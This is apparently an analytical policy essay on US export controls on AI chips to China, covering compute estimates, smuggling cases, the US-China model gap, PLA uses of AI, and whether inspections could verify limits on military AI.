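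China has much more computing power than its factories supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The institute attributed about 24% of that to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and 22% to smuggling, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. If those figures are right, nearly half of China's computing power comes through channels that Washington is trying to close.

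Other estimates differ. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth of all China's computing power in November, but a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. Training those models takes thousands of chips working together, and the foreign data centres have bigger clusters than most in China. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had put the country's total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating how much work Chinese AI companies do. The second method involved a lot of guesswork, so the close match is weaker evidence for the total than it seems.

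Renting servers abroad can be laborious. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with a finished model. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop such rentals, and there are early signs that it is working. Damac, a Dubai company that provides data centres for Alibaba, gave up a $49 million land deal in Malaysia a day after the rule took effect.

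ChinaTalk estimates that China's supply of computing power for advanced training will fall a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of its rented computing power that the rule cuts off. Cutting off half would set that supply back five or six months. The delay depends on how strictly the Commerce Department enforces the rule and how broadly it reads the exemption for systems that recommend products or videos. The company that runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor probably has ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as its main customer.

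### Nearly 900,000 approved chips and few deliveries

The Commerce Department approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to data that a House committee released in November, as reported by Reuters. If all of them were Nvidia H200s, they would have about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

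Few H200s seem to have reached China. Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying them in order to protect its own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes the shipments as stalled. So far this year, then, the Chinese government has done more than the American government to keep H200s out of China. Chinese companies did buy more than a million Nvidia graphics cards and use them for AI. These cards are meant for games and design work and fall just under the American export limits.

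ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security returned all the applications without acting on them.

Opponents of the H200 sales expected a huge effect. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculated that 890,000 of the chips would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. The same chips would add only about 19% to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress counts for China. The two institutes must be counting very different things, probably because one leaves out most rented and smuggled chips.

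### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips. Epoch guessed that investigators had noticed about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. It combined the resulting figure with a separate estimate based on how many dealers sell banned chips in China and how many chips each one sells.

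The biggest criminal case began in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people connected with the California server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder. The alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion of American technology, and the indictment says at least $510 million worth of servers reached China. In December 2025 an American export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check that the servers were there. According to the indictment, the officer saw dummy servers with stickers peeled off the real ones. The case is ongoing.

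Investigators have also been looking into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for more than two years. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may not all have gone to China. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026, and the Justice Department is investigating. The company denies wrongdoing.

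Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had long said there was no evidence that anyone was smuggling the company's chips into China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed it was happening, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a complicated supply chain in which the culprit might be "our customers’ customers’ customer".

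After Huang's testimony to senators, Nvidia can no longer dispute that smuggling happens, but he gave no figure for how much.

Trade records also suggest that servers are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by this much. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, though some smugglers may have changed routes. The United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026.

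### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to about nine months. Every model to top Epoch AI's index of combined test results since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The Institute for Progress puts the current gap at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine as American companies guard their models more closely and Chinese ones lose access to rented chips.

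Stanford University's AI Index reached a very different conclusion in April 2026. It said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. That percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so the percentage difference between them means little. The 39-point difference is more useful, because it predicts how often voters would prefer the American model:

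1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56, or 56% of the time

An even match would be 50%, so the models were close on the questions people tend to ask on Arena. Many of these are everyday questions that several models answer well, and harder tests show a larger gap. In November, the best American model scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. American and British government testers also found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

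An army would therefore lose little by using a Chinese model to summarise reports, but more by using one to break into a rival's networks.

### What better algorithms can replace

The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. The Institute for Progress estimates that this should put American models about 13 months ahead, twice the gap it observes, and attributes the difference to distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. If a 16-fold disadvantage puts Chinese models 13 months behind, a fourfold disadvantage would put them half as far behind, because 4 × 4 = 16. Distillation therefore helps Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips would.

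This calculation attributes to distillation everything that chips do not explain, but some of that may be due to efficient methods that Chinese researchers have invented themselves. Still, there is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. China rejects the American accusations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, which was less than outsiders had usually guessed.

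An H100 running at about half its top speed on 8-bit numbers performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips needed for one such training run is therefore:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 7.8 million) ≈ 13,000 H100s for 90 days

Huang was at least partly right when he told Patel that China has enough hardware to train a model like Mythos Preview. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), although linking its weaker chips together would waste some of their computing power.

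But the experiments that lead to better algorithms also use chips, not just the final training run. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His company, Anthropic, benefits from controls on its Chinese competitors, but executives at those competitors have also named the shortage of chips as a main obstacle.

China's six leading AI companies also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have fewer chips than those two even without export controls. This makes it hard to say how much of the seven-month gap the controls have caused.

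### Nvidia and DeepSeek in the PLA

The PLA uses American chips and Chinese models trained on them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul found evidence of both in its procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, and concluded that relaxing the controls would help the PLA. Anthropic says the PLA has bought systems that use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles and to support hacking.

A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. It also reported that the state weapons maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model to drive itself. Military-linked institutes were still filing patents that described work on Nvidia's A100, which Washington had restricted in 2022. Reuters could not tell whether the institutes had bought the chips before or after the ban.

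This evidence shows a path from civilian chips to the PLA that licence conditions can't easily block. The PLA is unlikely to run secret targeting software in a rented Malaysian data centre, but a Chinese company can train a model there and bring it home. Once the company publishes the model, the PLA can download it like anyone else. The evidence doesn't show how well the military systems work or whether combat units have them.

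No chip control would have stopped Chinese military researchers from using Llama, a free model from the American company Meta. In 2024, researchers at institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Science described adapting it to answer questions about military intelligence.

In Russia's case the important chips are much smaller. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that the V2U drone carried a Chinese-made minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module for robots and smart cameras. Even the most powerful version has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 1,100, below the lowest threshold in the AI chip rules. Sanctions forbid sales to Russia, but shops around the world sell the module for several hundred dollars, and a smuggler could carry a few dozen in a backpack.

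### How many chips a targeting system needs

A targeting system needs far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model. Suppose a Chinese headquarters receives live video from 1,000 drones, and its software searches ten images a second from each for ships and vehicles. A trillion operations per image is a generous allowance for this kind of software:

1,000 drones × 10 images per second × 10¹² operations = 10¹⁶ operations per second

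At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, ten H100s could do this. Real systems waste a lot of their chips' computing power, so 100 would be a safer number. With another 16, the headquarters could run a large language model like DeepSeek's V3 and summarise thousands of intelligence reports an hour.

| Task | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|
| Searching video from 1,000 drones | 10 to 100 |
| Running a large language model for one headquarters | 16 |
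| Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 13,000 |

These figures are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 to change the conclusion. As a check on the last row, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips of an older, slower type to train. Training the image-recognition software would also take little computing power, since a single H100 could perform the 10²¹ operations in about 12 days.

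About 230 of Huawei's newest chips could match the headquarters' 116 H100s, and Huawei is making 1.5 million chips this year. The whole system would also fall far below 758 H100s, the threshold for the American rule on rented chips. The Commerce Department aimed its 2022 rule partly at command-support software like this, but a chip shortage is unlikely to hold the PLA back, and false reports from frightened officers may limit it more.

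The controls could matter much more for military work that needs the best models or huge numbers of AI agents, such as designing weapons or searching for flaws in an enemy's software. The best example so far is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's hackers might have found many of those bugs before they were fixed.

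In this case a lead of several months made a practical difference, though it would matter less for tasks that existing models already do well. American forces were using an AI model in Iran in March 2026. With an average lag of seven months, China would have had one about as good by October.

### Faster chipmaking and rare-earth metals

The controls have given Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and it has said a more powerful training chip will be ready early in 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Beijing's instruction to avoid the H200 has also sent customers to Huawei, so the controls don't account for all of the growth.

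More customers do not solve Huawei's shortage of memory or its lack of the best chipmaking machines. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* judges that selling H100s and H200s would do little to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Chinese AI companies have also found it hard to switch to Huawei's chips. Using them delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. DeepSeek released that model, V4, in April 2026, but Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that it was unclear which stages of training had used Huawei's chips.

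Huang's warning that the controls would build up a rival industry therefore looks premature, but it could still come true in the 2030s. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, draws a similar lesson from CoCom, which delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology without preventing it.

China has also retaliated by restricting materials that American weapons makers need. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on December 3, 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers use these metals in radars, night-vision equipment and ammunition. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them, which go into missiles and fighter aircraft.

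China's April restrictions on rare earths were mainly a response to American tariffs, but they also helped it get chips. Lutnick said that the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart the flow of rare earths, according to SemiAnalysis. That October, China announced and then suspended wider rules under which it would generally have refused licences for foreign armed forces. Analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* warned that China might retaliate again over the November 2026 rule. Retaliation against controls meant to weaken the PLA could slow American arms production.

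### China's supply without the controls

Sales from before the controls tightened give some idea of what China might have bought since 2022 without them. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other newly restricted countries had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China alone had taken 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, it would have received 4.6 million H100-equivalents in one year, as many as the Institute for Progress estimates China now has from all sources.

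A lower estimate is based on what companies can afford. Heffernan cites projections that China's big technology companies will invest about $102 billion in 2026 and their American counterparts $764 billion, which puts the Chinese share at about 12%. That share of Nvidia's output would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Both this estimate and the higher one assume that Nvidia could not have made more chips and that Beijing would have let its companies buy them. Even the lower estimate is more than three times Huawei's output this year, so the controls have probably deprived China of a great deal of computing power.

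The controls' effect on China's models is less certain. With more chips, Chinese companies would have run more experiments and depended less on distillation, and some might have caught up. They would still have had less money than their American competitors.

There is hardly any direct evidence of how the controls have affected the armed forces. In 2024 Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that American restrictions had affected the university's AI research to some extent. Nobody seems to have publicly identified a Chinese weapon or command system that the PLA delayed or cancelled because it lacked chips, although the PLA would be unlikely to announce such a setback.

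## Can limits on military AI be checked, and would rivals accept them?

A government has to believe that its rivals will keep a treaty or a pledge of human control before it accepts one. Mutual inspections could address the fear of cheating, but governments have other worries too. They have seldom let rivals inspect weapons of any kind, and AI is harder to inspect than most weapons.

### Why inspections worry governments that aren't cheating

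Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is difficult because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also sees where it stores fuel and where the guards stand. An agreement has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not enough to help an attack.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In a simplified form that ignores the discount on future gains, secret arming isn't worth trying if:

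[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ (p × G) − k

Here p is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the watching state detects the programme if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, which the cheating state loses once the programme is detected. G is the gain from having the new weapon, and k is what the programme costs.

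Suppose S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If the programme has a 20% chance of success, the watching state must be able to detect at least 31% of cheating. If the chance is 30%, it must detect at least 57%. The faster a state can cheat, the more closely its rival has to watch. This is a problem for limits on software, which an army can change in an afternoon.

The inspected state also has to be safe. Roughly, this requires:

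A + B ≤ T

A is what the inspecting state could get by using what its inspectors had learned to attack or to build weapons of its own. B is what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. T is the total the two sides have to share if they keep the peace. If T is 100 and B is 44, A can be at most 56. If inspectors could detect 57% of cheating only with access that raised A to 60, no agreement would satisfy both conditions, even if neither government wanted a war.

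Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the naval powers limited battleships in 1922 and 1930 but never limited aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so checking a limit would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

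Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States went to war over weapons that did not exist.

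A rule on human control would run into the same difficulty. To check who approves strikes and how long they take, inspectors would have to sit in the command posts that an enemy would want to destroy first. Xi and Putin would have to let foreigners study how they personally control their armed forces. An American president would be no more likely to let Chinese officers watch Central Command choose targets.

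### A drone and a data centre

A technology is harder to inspect when outsiders cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors then need more access. Wide use by armed forces and businesses also makes inspection harder, because inspectors see more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Nuclear technology is difficult on only one of these counts. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but the industry is small and separate, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons are difficult on both. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and satellites now serve both armies and businesses. When the two superpowers discussed a ban in 1978–79, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, the United States refused, and they never agreed on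 a ban. AI looks more like anti-satellite weapons, since the same model can plan deliveries or rank targets, and armies are putting AI into almost everything.

Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every attack by a drone, and inspectors checked 1,000 of an army's 100,000 drones at random. If 1% of the drones carried forbidden software, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

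Inspecting a sample of drones would work very well if any forbidden software were kept on them. But the army could store it on a server and load it on the first day of a war, so inspectors would find nothing beforehand. Inspectors who read a drone's code would also learn how it recognises a target, and therefore how to fool it.

Governments could instead limit what a software update can't change, such as the number of large armed drones or where they are based. They could also judge an army by what its weapons do, as under the laws of war, although proof would come only after someone had died. An army could record who approved each attack and lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of the record with a neutral body, so that any later change could be detected. The record might show that an officer approved an attack in time, but not that the officer had looked at the evidence.

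A large data centre is much easier to find. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need:

10,000 × 700 watts = 7 megawatts

The rest of the servers, the network and the cooling bring the total to at least 10 megawatts, roughly what 8,000 American homes use on average. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also use 10 megawatts for a site of this size, and consider it about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. The site's cooling equipment looks out of place on a fairly small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, the whole site fits into a 12-metre container.

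The 10-megawatt limit comes from one public study, which found every large site in its sample and missed the four small ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the limit assumes that nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government could hide even a site with 100,000 chips, though with difficulty.

A company training a frontier model in three months would need more than 10,000 H100 chips, and satellites would probably detect them. A hypothetical headquarters searching video from 1,000 drones would need about 116, which would fit in two containers on a military base. As algorithms improve, more kinds of work will need too few chips for satellites to detect.

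Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. A nuclear inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that forbidden computing leaves no physical trace in a data centre. An inspector would see the same racks whether the machines were forecasting the weather or designing a missile.

### Which checks exist

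*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes six separate ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying, which all rely on people. Each method might be enough to verify compliance if it worked fully, so a country trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

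*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed. The table combines those ratings with the other evidence.

| Method | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept by cloud companies | Who rented how many chips | In use, but each company sees only its own customers |
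| Satellites and spying | Large undeclared data centres | In use |
| Visits by inspectors | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Possible now, but no AI treaty provides for them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and false records | Possible now, but no international programme exists |
| International chip register | Who owns each chip | Buildable soon |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software versions are close or arriving |
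| Outside sensors and network taps | Whether activity matches what the owner declared | Laboratory tests and designs |
| Tamper-resistant records on the chip | How much computing it did, and perhaps for which model | Needs years of research |

A chip register would be easier to compile because so few factories make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further investigation would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for a very large hidden data centre. Inspectors would also need to examine the chips themselves to avoid being fooled by dummies like those in the Super Micro case.

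Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. These checks could reveal that a chip had been smuggled, but not that a legally held chip was being used for forbidden work.

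Records made inside the chip could do more, since the chip would count its own operations and log fingerprints of the model it was training. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. The country being inspected would also have to trust that nobody had hidden a back door in the chip, and China would have good reason to distrust an American chip.

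Sensors outside the chip could avoid some of these problems. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and compared its readings with recordings of permitted work. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip behaved the same way, a site with 10,000 of them would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine readings from many chips.

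Military agreements face a bigger problem, because the sensor separates training a model from running a finished one, and targeting software is a finished model. The system treated answering questions as permitted work, and nothing in the test suggests that it could distinguish a question about hospital beds from one about which buildings to bomb.

Other technical ideas are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but it is only a schematic design. A draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify. Armed forces would be unlikely to accept this for the computers that run their air defences.

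Whistleblowers need no new technology, and they might be the only source able to report that officers in a headquarters approve every target without reading the file. But Baker and colleagues point out that a whistleblower programme works less well when few people know the secret and all of them are loyal. Speaking out is also more dangerous in Moscow or Beijing, where a whistleblower would risk a long prison sentence, than in Washington, where they can go to a journalist or a member of Congress. The country that is easier to watch would have to accept less certainty about compliance than its rival had.

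*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could probably check many agreements, even at short notice, if they wanted to enough, but that most of the methods need years of work first. That seems right for limits on training large models, but none of these methods comes close to checking how much autonomy an army gives a drone.

### Chemical and biological weapons

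The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives some idea of what inspections achieve. It has a permanent body of inspectors who visit military sites and chemical factories. They watched member states destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to create it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

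Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing secrets from American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. This closely resembles the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model.

Inspections explain only part of the difference. Modern armies had found chemical weapons clumsy and of limited use, and Washington and Moscow already wanted to get rid of old stocks. Inspections also didn't stop all cheating. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons, but Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury a few months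 later. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

Inspectors have been much better at confirming what governments declared than at finding what they hid. A large data centre is a bit like a chemical weapons depot, because its owner can declare it and inspectors can visit it repeatedly. Targeting software is closer to a biological weapons programme, which needs little space, uses the same equipment as peaceful work and can restart quickly after inspectors leave.

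### Does a large lead help?

Even if the technical problems could be solved, governments would need a reason to sign an agreement. Anthropic wants a large American lead partly because it expects that lead to help in talks with China. It also says a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety tests and make governments afraid to regulate.

Trump draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after Xi's visit in September, according to CBS News. He put the lead at a year or more, well above the seven-month average in Epoch AI's index. He and Xi still agreed to hold talks and set up the incident channel, but neither the talks nor the channel requires the United States to reveal much.

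Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at an event reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks about cooperation. If he is right, a larger US lead might help such talks by convincing Chinese leaders that they can't win.

China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that a country that is behind in military AI might not accept limits. Trump puts the American arsenal at about 4,000 weapons, Russia's at 3,800 and China's at 400 to 500, according to The New Indian Express. Outnumbered eight or ten to one, China has chosen to build more weapons rather than negotiate limits, and says the other two must cut their arsenals first. The comparison may not hold for AI, because China can hope to close a gap in warheads by making more of them, whereas a lead in AI that kept growing might look permanent.

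These views conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic and McGuire are talking mainly about what China would accept, and Trump about what the United States would offer. A large lead could make China more willing to sign an agreement but the United States less willing to offer anything. In that case, the lead would strengthen Washington's bargaining position without leading to an agreement.

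History doesn't clearly show whether rivals are more likely to accept limits when one of them is ahead or when they are equal. In 1922 Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, partly because it knew that American shipyards could outbuild its own. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and proposed international control of them, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own three years later. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear missiles in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which had made missiles easier to count by then. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in the number of missiles, so advocates of talks between equals can cite this case too.

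Governments sometimes want arms-control agreements that favour their own side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between agreements meant to disarm, to make war less likely, and to gain an advantage, and finds that President Nixon's team pursued all three aims at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Washington could therefore seek limits on Chinese AI that also protected the American lead. Beijing would notice and want something in return, such as more chips.

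*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that meaningful agreements between the United States and its rivals are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the present international order and its rivals want to change it. However, the United States and the Soviet Union also had opposed aims in 1987, when they signed a treaty to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty and left it in 2019.

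The next two years may provide better evidence. If the November chip rule widens America's lead in AI, Anthropic's argument implies that Beijing will offer more in the talks, such as reporting incidents or allowing outside tests of its models. Beijing will instead put off any limits and spend more on catching up if the nuclear precedent is a better guide. Washington would also have to offer something, such as a delay in training or looser chip controls, because otherwise nobody could tell whether China had refused a fair offer. Even then, a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs could wreck the talks for reasons unrelated to the lead.

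A small trial would distinguish between some of these explanations. The United States and China could each let the other put power sensors on one civilian data centre for six months. This would barely reduce the United States' lead and would not stop China from catching up, so if either refused, it would suggest that the main obstacle was fear of what the inspectors might see.
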